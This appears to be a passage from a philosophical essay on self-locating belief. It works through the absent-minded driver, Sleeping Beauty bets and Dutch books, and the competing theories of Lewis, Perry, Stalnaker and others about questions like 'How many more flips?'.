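There is certain to be one more flip. Half the time it lands tails, which leaves the onlooker with as many further flips to expect as before. So the value *v* of the "further" ticket satisfies *v* = 1 + *v*/2, which makes it $2, and it is worth $2 at every stage until the coin lands heads. The "total" ticket is worth $3 more, or $5. An ordinary table of acts against states gives the same results:

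| After three tails | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 | Later states | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … | |
| Buy a "further" ticket | $1 | $2 | $3 | … | $2 |
| Buy a "total" ticket | $4 | $5 | $6 | … | $5 |

The onlooker's place affects only how we fill in the table. After a fourth tail, a "total" ticket still pays $5 in state 5, but a "further" ticket bought then pays $1 in that state instead of $2. So buying a "further" ticket is a different act at each moment, even if the onlooker always describes it in the same words. Once we fix the moment of purchase, we can fill in the table using states alone.

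An onlooker who has lost count and knows only that there have been two or three tails needs a separate column for each place. The "further" ticket is still worth $2 to them if they assign probabilities to places as thirders do, but only $1.75 if they assign them as halfers do. So a thirder would buy it for $1.90 and a halfer would not.

Adding these columns is roughly what Lewis had in mind when he said that very little happens to decision theory if centred worlds replace worlds. His example is Lingens, the amnesiac, who has worked out that he is one of two lost men. One is on the sixth floor of the Stanford library and has to go down to get out, and the other is on a lower floor of the Widener library and has to go up. Lewis lists eight cases, according to which man Lingens is and which way each man goes, but these belong to only four sorts of worlds. In a world where both men go down, Lingens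 escapes if he is the man at Stanford and stays lost if he is the man at Widener. Separating these outcomes requires ranking centred worlds instead of worlds.

Neither amnesiac's choice affects whether the other escapes. Lewis's remark is harder to assess when one person may visit both places and their choice at the first determines whether they reach the second.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar planning the trip home. The road has two junctions. Turning off at the first leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), and turning off at the second leads home (worth 4). Continuing past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The junctions look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

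"Is there another junction after this one?" is a de se question. On any trip that reaches both junctions, the answer is yes at the first and no at the second. The driver wants to continue if the answer is yes and turn off if it is no, but has to make one plan for both junctions.

If the plan is always to turn off, the driver gets 0, and if it is always to continue, they get 1. They can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose they continue with probability *p* at each junction. They get home if they continue once and then turn off, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and they reach the motel with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>. The plan is therefore worth

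4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>2</sup> = 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>.

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero when *p* is 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. Its expected payoff is 4/3.

Now suppose the driver reaches a junction. A driver who follows this plan on many trips reaches the first junction every time and the second on two trips out of three. So 3/5 of the junctions they see are first junctions, and it seems reasonable to assign a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If they are, a new probability *p* of continuing is worth 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>, as before. If they are at the second, it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. The average is

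3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*<sup>2</sup>.

This is highest when *p* is 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. So the driver seems to have a reason to change the plan, although their preferences are the same and they always knew that they would reach a junction. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both junctions would average only 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 they expected in the bar.

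A driver who expects to continue with probability 1/3 should assign 3/4 to being at the first junction, and continuing with probability 1/2 then looks best. Only 4/9 leads to no further revision, and it is worth about 1.19 per trip on average.

### One choice for one junction

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply that the case contains no paradox. According to Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they argue that a driver at one junction can determine only what they do there, and that the driver knows whatever reasoning applies at one junction also applies at the other.

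So suppose the driver assigns 3/5 to being at the first junction and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. The two acts now have the following values:

- Turning off is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing from the first junction leads to the motel with probability 2/3 and home with probability 1/3, so it is worth 2. Continuing from the second is worth 1. Overall, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

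Turning off and continuing are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. The only stable probability of continuing is 2/3, because a driver who expected to continue more often would do better to turn off, and one who expected to continue less often would do better to continue.

This shows what was odd about the calculation that favoured 1/3. It assumed that a driver at the first junction will also use the new probability at the second, but that a driver at the second junction got there by following the old plan. It therefore combined the old plan's good chance of reaching the second junction with the new plan's higher chance of turning off there, and no driver can have both on every trip.

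Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan made in advance always passes this test of changing one choice at a time. But this depends on randomising, because neither act is stable if the driver has to choose one outright. Someone who expects always to continue should turn off, and someone who expects always to turn off should conclude that they are at the first junction and continue. A Less Wrong post, *the absent minded driver*, points this out and asks why the driver shouldn't recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out. That gives the right result without needing a probability for being at the first junction, but it doesn't explain why a reasonable belief about one's place should have no role in the choice.

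Piccione and Rubinstein also question the assumption that the driver can change his choice at one junction without changing it at the other. Because the circumstances at the two junctions are identical, a change of mind at one might be evidence of a change at the other. They find both the assumption and its opposite appealing, but neither universally valid.

### Causes and evidence

This disagreement corresponds to one between two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theorists evaluate it by what one should expect on learning that one has performed it. At a junction, a driver who follows the causal theory treats the choice at the other junction as fixed. A driver who follows the evidential theory and settles on a probability *p* takes this as evidence that *p* is also their probability at the other junction,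 whether it is ahead or behind.

For the evidential driver, the probability of being at the first junction therefore varies with *p*. A thirder assigns it 1/(1 + *p*), which makes the expected payoff

(8*p* − 6*p*<sup>2</sup>)/(1 + *p*).

This is highest when *p* is about .53. A halfer gives each complete trip the probability it had in the bar and divides that probability among the junctions on the trip. The expected payoff is then still 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>, so *p* = 2/3 is still best.

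| | Causal: this junction only | Evidential: both junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | continues with probability .67, worth 1.33 per trip | .53, worth 1.28 |
| Halfer | .74, worth 1.32 | .67, worth 1.33 |

So two of the four combinations agree with the plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), which builds on a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, covers both in general. The best plan made in advance is always stable for causal thirders, and also for evidential double-halfers who assume that changing their minds affects only situations they cannot tell apart.

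For causal thirders, the stable choices are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum of the plan's value. In the driver's case, the stable choice is where the slope 4 − 6*p* is zero. But a point can meet these conditions without being the best plan. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method exists, which is one reason to study stable choices instead.

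In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) defend .53. They describe each place the driver might be by the trip's destination and a time, and some of these places are already off the road. On reaching a junction, the driver rules these out, which makes longer trips more probable. They argue that the driver has therefore learned something on the road and can depart from the plan without being inconsistent. This may justify the change in belief, but a driver who acts on the new belief at every junction does worse on average than one who keeps to the plan.

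Tewolde and colleagues mention practical reasons to study such cases. A program that takes over when a human driver makes a serious mistake may have to judge how good that driver is without being allowed to store information about them. People may also run many copies of one program, or simulate it before they use it, and the program may be unable to tell whether it is simulated or real.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, apply this idea to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone and leave a second box with a smaller sum. Causal decision theorists usually take both boxes, because the prediction is in the past. But the predictor might have made its prediction by simulating you, and you might be the simulation. In that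 case, taking one box would cause the predictor to put the million in. So the causal theorist's choice depends on the de se question of whether they are the simulation.

Lewis was right that the driver's problem needs no new kind of mathematical object. The driver can assign probabilities to the two junctions and payoffs to what follows from each. But the junctions are not mutually exclusive, as worlds are, since one trip can include both. The probability of being at the second junction also depends on what the driver does at the first, whereas in Leonard Savage's classic theory of choice, as Piccione and Rubinstein note, the state is independent of the act. The best plan remains best as people carry it out if they remember everything. Otherwise, one has to decide how much a single choice settles, which centred worlds alone do not determine.

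### What do bets show about credence?

One might try to settle the dispute over Sleeping Beauty by asking what she should bet. Suppose that at every waking someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys at price *q*, she gains 1 − *q* on heads and loses 2*q* on tails, because she then wakes twice and buys two worthless tickets. She breaks even on average when these amounts are equal, which happens when *q* is 1/3.

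Whether this result favours thirders depends on how Beauty thinks about her purchases. A causal thirder pays up to 1/3, and a causal halfer pays up to 1/2 and loses on average. An evidential halfer takes buying now as a sign that she buys at every waking, so she counts the loss on tails twice and pays at most 1/3, although she is 50 per cent confident of heads. An evidential thirder also counts the loss twice, but she has already given the tails wakings extra probability, so she pays at most 1/5. A Beauty who pays at most 1/3 could therefore have a credence in heads of either 1/3 or 1/2.

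The same happens with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock gave a Dutch book against causal halfers. A simple version works as follows:

| Against a causal halfer | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | −$15 | +$15 |
| Bet at each waking | +$10 | −$10, twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet seems fair to her when she makes it, and a tiny bonus would lead her to accept it. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet, because she expects it to win $10 or lose $20 with equal probability. But Briggs showed in 2010 that an evidential thirder is open to a different Dutch book. In a simple version, Beauty wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails in the Sunday bet, and at each waking she loses $20 on heads or wins $5 on tails. She thinks the waking bet is fair, since 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3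 × 10 = 0, but she again loses $5 in total whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a more general result about "additive" games, in which each choice adds its own amount to the total without affecting other wakings. In these games, causal thirders always maximise the total payout expected in advance, and causal halfers sometimes do not. Suppose Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 at each waking if it landed tails. A causal halfer compares $1.50 for Left with $1 for Right and chooses Left. But choosing Right every time is worth $2 on average, since tails brings two payments. The thirder succeeds because the average weights the payout at each possible waking by the full chance of its coin result, and the thirder's credences are proportional to these chances.

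Conitzer doesn't think this settles what Beauty should believe. In another of his games, Three Awakenings, she wakes three times whatever happens and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is a causal decision theorist who assumes that her other two choices are the same as each other. Whether both are Left or both are Right, pressing Right now earns $100 more than pressing Left. So she presses Right all three times and gets $100, when pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

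Beauty's credences are not the problem, because everyone agrees that she should assign 1/3 to each day. If she may randomise, the best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 15 per cent, which is worth about $221, but always pressing Right is also stable. Conitzer adds that, in a variant of the game, someone with plainly mistaken beliefs can do better because the mistake stops them from reasoning their way to the bad choice. So a poor result does not show that the beliefs behind it were wrong.

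Evidential halfers have their own problem in additive games. Suppose a three-sided coin lands heads, tails or on its edge, each with probability 1/3. On heads, Beauty wakes once in a red room, and on tails once in a blue room. On edge, she wakes once in each. (Conitzer's version has no colours, only two situations that Beauty can tell apart.) Left pays $3 on heads or tails, and Right pays $2 at each waking on edge. Always choosing Left is worth $2 on average, and always choosing Right $1.33. When Beauty wakes in the red room, she thinks heads and edge equally likely. The rooms are symmetrical, so choosing Right is strong evidence that she also chooses Right in the blue room. She therefore values Right at 1/2 × $4 = $2 and Left at 1/2 × $3 = $1.50, and chooses Right.

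Tewolde and colleagues consider a version of evidential reasoning that avoids this result, because when Beauty decides in the red room, it holds fixed what she does in the blue one. A strict evidential theorist could reply that this restriction is arbitrary, because if the two rooms give her equally good reasons, her choice in one is evidence about her choice in the other, even though she can tell the rooms apart.

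Conitzer also describes a Beauty whose bets would reveal her credence more directly. She gets her reward at once, in chocolate, and cares only about the very near future. If she knows that she will wake on both days and get chocolate only on Tuesday, she hopes that today is Tuesday, which is a desire about her own place. What she does at other wakings doesn't matter to her, so causal and evidential reasoning should agree. But she also doesn't care about the average over a whole experiment, which was the independent standard by which the halfer seemed to do badly. Conitzer suspects that we may learn little more from such a restricted case than from the original puzzle.

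## Can the question be asked without centred worlds?

Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver have to assign probabilities to places within a world, as though "I am at the first junction" were a possibility. Several philosophers deny that such places are possibilities, or that we need them to describe what people believe. These philosophers need another account of an onlooker who asks "How many more flips?" after the second of five flips, when the answer is three, and again after the third, when the answer is two.

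### A new question after every flip

On the simplest alternative, "How many more?" expresses a different question after each flip. After the second flip it means "How many flips come after the second?", and after the third it means "How many come after the third?" Each of these questions is a partition of worlds. Someone who keeps count will form the same beliefs about the coin on this view as on Lewis's, because the belief rule depends only on how the question divides the states that the current evidence leaves open.

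But an onlooker who asks "How many more?" twice seems to share something with their earlier self, even though the two questions differ. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, offers an account of what is shared, based on a distinction between what people believe and the state they are in when they believe it. Supermarket shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" each believe something about a different person, but they are all in the same belief state, which is why we expect them all to look in their own carts.

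According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief state of this kind determines which proposition someone believes only together with their situation. Being in the "three more" state amounts to believing that there are five flips in total after the second flip, and six after the third. We can treat wondering the same way, so that the onlooker stays in one state of wondering but asks about a new partition of worlds after each flip.

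Perry notes that people usually change their belief state in order to keep a belief. As noon approaches and passes, a professor moves from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" and then to "The meeting has begun". These are different ways of believing the same thing about noon, and they lead to different actions: preparing, setting off and apologising. Rip Van Winkle woke after twenty years in the same belief states he had fallen asleep in, and so acquired many new and mostly false beliefs. Similarly, someone who thinks "three more" after the second flip and dozes through the third will wake still thinking "three more", which is now false.

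For a single onlooker, Perry's states and Lewis's sets contain the same information. Let (*n*, *x*) be the point after *x* flips in the history with *n* flips. Lewis's answer "three more" is the set of all pairs for which *n* − *x* = 3. Perry's state pairs each *x* with a set of histories, which here contains only the history with *x* + 3 flips. To get Perry's state from Lewis's set, we list for each *x* the histories *n* for which (*n*, *x*) is in the set. To go back, we collect all the pairs (*n*, *x*) in which *n* is on the list for *x*. Ninan says in *Self-Location and Other-Location* that it isn't entirely clear whether Lewis and Perry differ in substance or only in their use of words.

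Without Perry's states, the series of questions doesn't capture everything an onlooker might not know. Suppose an onlooker who has lost count reads a reliable forecast that the coin will first land heads on the fifth flip. They now know that three flips come after the second, two after the third, and one after the fourth, so they can answer every question in the series. But they still don't know how many more flips there will be. If there have been three so far, "How many more?" means "How many come after the third?", and they already know the answer to that.

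Perry can say that this onlooker believes the right proposition, that two flips follow the third, but isn't in the right state, "two more". The onlooker is then wondering which of several states to be in, and a division into "one more", "two more" and so on is the same as Lewis's partition.

An onlooker who has miscounted raises a problem too. Suppose there have been three flips and they think there have been two. If their question depends on where they think they are, it is "How many come after the second?" The correct answer to that is three, but the correct answer to "How many more?" is two. If their question depends on where they really are, it is "How many come after the third?" The answer is then two, as it should be, but they would deny that they were asking about the third flip. Perry makes a similar point about himself. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher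 in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. His belief that such a philosopher was making a mess would then be false, but his belief that *he* was making a mess would still be true.

One could reply that at each moment we have access to a special proposition that nobody can express at any other time. Perry has no conclusive argument against such propositions, but he rejects the idea of private perspectives that goes with them. They would not help with the coin anyway, because nobody could ask the same question at two different times.

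### Stalnaker: not knowing where you are in the world

Robert Stalnaker uses centred worlds but denies that the centres represent additional possibilities. In his models, a belief state connects a person to the worlds compatible with their beliefs, and marks who they are and what time it is in each one. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* explains that, unlike in Lewis's theory, a belief state never marks two centres in the same world. So anyone who is unsure who they are or what time it is must also be unsure which world is actual, which makes Lewis's case of the two gods impossible.

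The paper illustrates this with Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, who knows that he is hungry but not that Lingens is. Two worlds are enough to model this. In the actual world, he is Lingens and Lingens is hungry. In the other, he is Perry, and Perry is hungry but Lingens is not. He can't tell which world is actual, but he is hungry in both, so he knows that he is hungry. He doesn't know that Lingens is hungry, because Lingens is hungry in only one of them.

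The same idea can turn "How many more?" into a partition of worlds. The onlooker who has lost count is having a particular thought, which is an event in the world's history. In one world with five flips, this thought occurs between the second and third flips, so the answer to "How many flips come after this thought?" is three. In another five-flip world, the thought occurs between the third and fourth flips, so the answer is two. The question never has two answers in one world.

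Chance differences such as a noise outside or an itch will usually distinguish the two worlds. But the onlooker might have two thoughts that are exactly alike, one before the third flip and one after. The two worlds then contain the same events in the same order and differ only in which thought is *this* one. Stalnaker accepts such differences between worlds. When others appealed to them in the case of the gods, Lewis replied that the gods could know these facts too. We can adapt his reply. A written history could name the two thoughts and state that A comes before the third flip and B after it. The onlooker may read this and still wonder whether the present thought is A or B. Stalnaker can answer that the onlooker doesn't know which thought the history calls "A", and that this, too, is a fact about the world.

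If we treat places as worlds, we still have to decide how probable they are. When Beauty wakes, she has a particular thought. If that thought was certain to occur however the coin landed, its occurrence is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. But perhaps there are two possible thoughts, and both occur if the coin lands tails, while only one occurs if it lands heads, with each equally likely. Her thought then has a probability of 1/2 given heads and 1 given tails, so the probability of heads falls to (1/4) ÷ (3/4), or 1/3. Halfers and thirders then disagree about how likely a particular thought was to exist.

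Schwarz, in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, objects that Stalnaker's constraint requires people to know too much from the start. In his example, two ideally rational agents, A and B, begin with no information and end up knowing everything, including who they are. At the end, A knows that she is A in world *w*, and B knows that she is B in *w*. Since the constraint forbids a belief state from leaving open two locations in the same world, A can never have left open that she was B in *w*. So before she had any evidence, she knew that if *w* was actual, she was A. Stalnaker might dismiss agents without any information as science fiction, but Schwarz replies that this fiction is central to attractive versions of Bayesian epistemology.

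Schwarz also finds a gap in the account of action. Suppose two people want to meet, and both know that to do so one of them has to turn left and the other right. They have the same beliefs and desires about the world, yet they should turn in different directions. Standard decision theory says that people with the same beliefs, desires and options should make the same choice. Stalnaker's centres might explain the difference by linking each person to their own place, but he doesn't say how. On Lewis's theory, the two people have different beliefs.

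Reports of what people know raise a further difficulty. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* adds a simple account of such reports, on which a name always stands for the same person. Some principles that Stalnaker accepts then fail, including the principle that people who know something know that they know it. The paper considers treating names as descriptions to save these principles, but finds that this also has problems. Weber argues in *Indexical Beliefs and Communication* that Stalnaker's proposal fails altogether.

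### Is "now" just another name?

Other philosophers think the examples reveal nothing new. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, rewrite the supermarket story without any thoughts about oneself. A shopper keeps passing Superman while looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. The shopper then realises that Superman is Clark Kent, stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. Here, too, a change in belief explains a change in behaviour, but this is an instance of Gottlob Frege's familiar puzzle about how people can believe something of an object under one name and not under another.

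Magidor calls the opposing view "the myth of the de se" and argues mainly against Lewis's claim that we need centred worlds. Morgan (2023) explains the sceptics' suggestion with an analogy. Mammals native to Wyoming or France have important things in common, such as warm blood, but only because all mammals have them. Likewise, thoughts about oneself might have important things in common only because all thoughts have them.

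Stokke uses "essentialism" for the claim that intentional action requires de se thoughts, and "exceptionalism" for the claim that such thoughts require us to depart from the usual theories of belief and desire. Cappelen and Dever reject both, but someone could accept essentialism and still deny that Lewis's new contents are necessary. Only exceptionalism matters to whether the coin question needs centred worlds.

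The shopper in the Superman case thinks of one person in two ways, while the onlooker watching the coin thinks of two moments in the same way, as "now". We can also think of two different people in the same way. Someone who sees a stranger on Monday and a different stranger on Tuesday may wonder "How tall is that man?" both times. The answers may differ, but few people would conclude that a single question had changed its answer. A sceptic can likewise treat "How many more flips?" as two questions that the onlooker thinks of in the same way.

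The sceptics also have a good reply to the argument that partitions of worlds can't represent what the forecast reader wonders. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" stand for the same man in every world, then "Is Superman Clark Kent?" has the same answer in every world where he exists. Its partition of those worlds has only one cell, so on the partition theory there is nothing to wonder about. The theory therefore needs to account for ways of thinking about people even for questions that aren't about the asker's own place in the world.

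Someone who models questions as partitions of worlds can handle the Superman question by replacing the names with descriptions, since "Is the reporter the man in the cape?" has different answers in different worlds. The same method works for most people who lose count. They can ask how many flips come after the moment when they hear a dog bark, if they hear only one bark. The method fails if the onlooker has exactly the same experience before and after a flip, because no description in terms of that experience singles out one moment. So self-location raises a difficulty that the Superman case doesn't, but only in unusual circumstances.

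Ruth Millikan imagines creatures that have no word like "I". Each has a special name that it uses only in thoughts about itself, so John might use "JP" and David "DL". The encyclopedia points out that this shows only that such thoughts could exist without words like "I". The idea works less well for "now". A creature could use one name for itself all its life, but it would need a new name for the present after every flip. It would also have to know when to stop using the old one, which someone who loses count does not know. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant in 1979.

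The sceptics are right that a theory of ways of thinking could cover the coin too. But it would have to explain why "now" is a way of thinking that applies to each moment in turn. The encyclopedia similarly replies to them that even if thoughts about oneself are ordinary propositions that people believe in a special way, this way of believing is still distinctive.

### Propositions for belief, properties for something else

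Caie and Ninan argue that people believe propositions. They keep self-ascription as a separate relation to properties and consider two ways to explain it in terms of belief. Self-ascribing a property is either believing, of the person one is, that they have it, or believing a particular de dicto proposition. They find the second account more attractive on balance.

An example in Ninan's *De Se Attitudes* (2009) raises a difficulty for the first account. John is running for election and has drunk too much. He watches a candidate on television and becomes convinced that this man will win, without realising that he is watching himself. He is pessimistic about his own chances. "John expects that he will win" has a true reading here, but "John expects to win" is false. If self-ascribing victory were just believing of John that he will win, John would seem to self-ascribe it. A defender of the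 first account would have to say that John believes a different proposition on the basis of what he sees on television.

Property theorists can't rely on properties alone to distinguish thoughts about oneself, either. Wüstholz compares the belief that Beta is happy with the odd belief "I am such that Beta is happy". Only the second seems to be about oneself, but on Lewis's theory both are self-ascriptions of the same property, being such that Beta is happy. Similarly, "There are five flips in total" and "I am in a history with five flips in total" correspond to the same set of centred worlds. This doesn't change how many flips an onlooker expects, but it means a set of centred worlds doesn't fully capture what makes a thought first-personal.

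Caie and Ninan leave time aside, but we can extend their view to the coin by treating each momentary stage of the onlooker as a believer, as Lewis did. After the second flip, the onlooker believes the proposition that three flips follow that stage. After the third, a later stage may believe that three flips follow *it*, which is a different proposition. Both stages self-ascribe the same property. If we distinguish two kinds of wondering in the same way, the onlooker wonders about a new proposition after each flip but keeps asking which property to self-ascribe. Centred worlds then remain useful for describing the second kind of wondering, even though they are not what people believe.

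### A time but no self

The number of flips to come depends only on the history and the time, so the question may not need a marked individual. Temporalists hold that a proposition can be true at one time and false at another. Perry's example is the proposition that Elizabeth is Queen of England, which was true in 1960 but not in 1940. If we use pairs of worlds and times instead of worlds alone, "How many more flips?" is a partition whose cells are the same diagonals as before.

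This is a smaller change than Lewis's, and it is enough for the original example but not for every question about one's place. The time traveller and their younger self share a world and a time but have different answers to "How many more flips will I see?", so only a centre that marks an individual can separate them. Separating the two gods requires such a centre for the same reason.

Perry objects that adding times to propositions doesn't explain action. In his example, a professor researching words like "now" has written "My meeting starts now" on the board. For hours he has believed that what this sentence expresses is true at noon. We have no reason to expect him to move when noon arrives, because he may not realise that it is noon. Similarly, an onlooker with a camera might believe all along that "one more flip" is true after the fourth flip, and still fail to start filming when the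 time comes.

Temporalists can reply that to believe such a proposition is to take it to be true *now*, and that believing it to be true at noon is a different belief. The professor had only the second belief. This answers the objection, but "taking to be true now" then has to play the role that self-ascription plays for Lewis. Temporalists also inherit the problem of revising beliefs, since conditioning can't make someone give up the certainty that there have been only two flips.

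### Sharing the question with someone else

Lewis's view makes it hard to explain how people discuss questions with one another. If the possible answers are properties that each person ascribes to themselves, it isn't obvious how two people can ask the same question or contradict each other.

Two people in the same room can share the question "How many more?" fairly easily, even if their evidence differs. Suppose Ann and Cara have both counted two tails, but Cara has also learned that the coin will land heads by the seventh flip. In a history with five flips, Ann's centred world is (5, {3, 4, 5, …}) and Cara's is (5, {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}). The partition covers all such pairs, and both of these lie in the cell for "three more". With a threshold of 99 per cent, Ann believes there will be at most seven more flips, and Cara believes there will be at most five. If Cara tells her this, Ann can adopt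 the same belief.

They can also disagree. Perry imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook, and would mark the same sentences in it as true, but disagree about where they are. Suppose that Ann and Bob both know from the forecast that there will be five flips, but Ann thinks there have been two so far and Bob thinks three. Ann says "three more" and Bob says "two more". They agree about how many flips come after the second and how many come after the third, so their disagreement isn't about any of the questions in the series. On Lewis's theory, they self-ascribe incompatible properties, and since they are at the same moment, they can't both be right. Temporalists can say much the same. Stalnaker can plausibly say that they disagree about when their conversation takes place, since a complete history would settle that.

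This is possible because "three more" is true for everyone at a given moment. The encyclopedia describes a family of theories, including one from Egan, that build on this. People can pass on some thoughts about their place unchanged, such as "We are in Amsterdam", because speakers and listeners usually share the relevant place. They can't do this with "I am fifty years old". People in the room can safely pass on "three more" to each other, but not in a letter that a friend reads after the next flip.

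One reply, known as recentring, is that the reader should adopt a different belief from the writer's, here "two more". Sarah Moss suggests instead that people communicate only ordinary propositions about the world. Given what a person is certain of, each of their beliefs about their own place in the world is equivalent to some ordinary proposition. A writer who is certain that there have been two flips can convert "three more" into "five in total", and a reader who knows that there have been three flips can convert it back into "two more".

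Moss's method depends on the writer having a suitable proposition. Suppose the flipper tells a writer who has lost count that there are exactly three more flips. The writer can't work out the total from this. They could use the proposition that three flips follow the writing of this very letter. But if two letters are exactly alike, that proposition requires worlds that differ only in which letter is which, as in the case of the two exactly similar thoughts. Stalnaker, who takes a similar approach, accepts that it requires such worlds.

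A third proposal represents the speaker and the addressee together. Ninan uses worlds in which both are marked, partly to explain commands. If John mistakes Mary for her sister and tells her "Mary has to leave", he hasn't told Mary to leave, because he hasn't addressed the order to her as "you". On Ninan's account, the content of "Please leave" is the set of world-speaker-addressee triples in which the addressee leaves. Torre, in *Centered Assertion*, also treats what people assert as sets of worlds with several centres. In *The essential contextual*, Stalnaker (2011) modifies Lewis's centred worlds to describe the common ground of a conversation (what the speakers presume they all know), so that it can include who and where they are.

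Ninan leaves times out of his model, but the letter needs two of them. Let *n* be the number of flips in total, *x* the number when the writer wrote the letter, and *y* the number when the friend reads it. The letter's content is then the set of triples for which

*n* − *x* = 3.

If the friend knows that there has been one flip since, then *y* = *x* + 1, so *n* − *y* = 2. Writer and reader share a single content, and each works out what it implies about their own place. They also share the question of how many flips were to come when the writer wrote the letter.

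If the friend has no idea how long ago that was, the letter doesn't tell them how many flips remain. They can still accept that *n* − *x* = 3, and it seems natural to count this as agreeing with the writer. Caie and Ninan's objection concerns harder cases, in which agents don't know who they are. On their own propositional view, the condition for agreement is simpler, since two people agree when they believe the same proposition. But the friend still has to find out which proposition the writer believed, and if the letter is undated, that can be as hard as finding the right property.

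Ninan describes two ways to understand contents with several centres. On the first, as on Lewis's theory, the same content can be true for one person and false for another. On the second, contents about oneself are propositions that only one person can entertain, so two onlookers could not share the question "How many more flips will I see?", although each could ask it about the other.

### What the views imply about the coin

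All of these views can assign the same beliefs to someone who has counted the flips. They differ in how they describe an onlooker who asks again after a flip, and in their accounts of what is missing when someone knows from the forecast that there will be five flips but has lost count.

| View | "How many more?", asked again after a flip | What the forecast reader lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A series of questions, and nothing else | a new question | nothing |
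| Perry | the same state, but a new question | the right belief state |
| Stalnaker | a new question, about a new thought | knowledge of when this thought occurs |
| Sceptics about the de se | a new question, thought of in the same way | knowledge of a fact under the heading "now" |
| Caie and Ninan, extended to times | a new proposition, but the same property to self-ascribe | a self-ascription, which some propositional belief explains |
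| Temporalism | the same question | knowledge of the time |
| Lewis | the same question | knowledge of their own place |

The series of questions on its own gives the wrong result in the last column, because there is clearly something the reader doesn't know. On all the other views, the reader has something to learn.

The case of the hundred coins raises some difficulty for views that posit a new question after every round. On these views, the onlooker loses a belief after one failure because the question has changed, and so breaks no principle about a single question. But we then need to explain why each new question groups the rounds in the same way as the last, with five rounds in "soon" and, in the small version of the case, the next 495 in "in between".

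Lewis and the temporalists can readily explain this by saying that the onlooker has had one question all along, with boundaries defined relative to the present. Perry can say that the onlooker has stayed in one state, and the sceptics can appeal to one way of thinking. Stalnaker's partitions are about different thoughts, and the first partition does not determine how the onlooker should divide the rounds that follow the next thought. He could add that people tend to group the future the same way whenever they think about it, but that would be a fact about the onlooker's habits, not about the question. On Lewis's theory, the consistent grouping follows from what the onlooker is asking.
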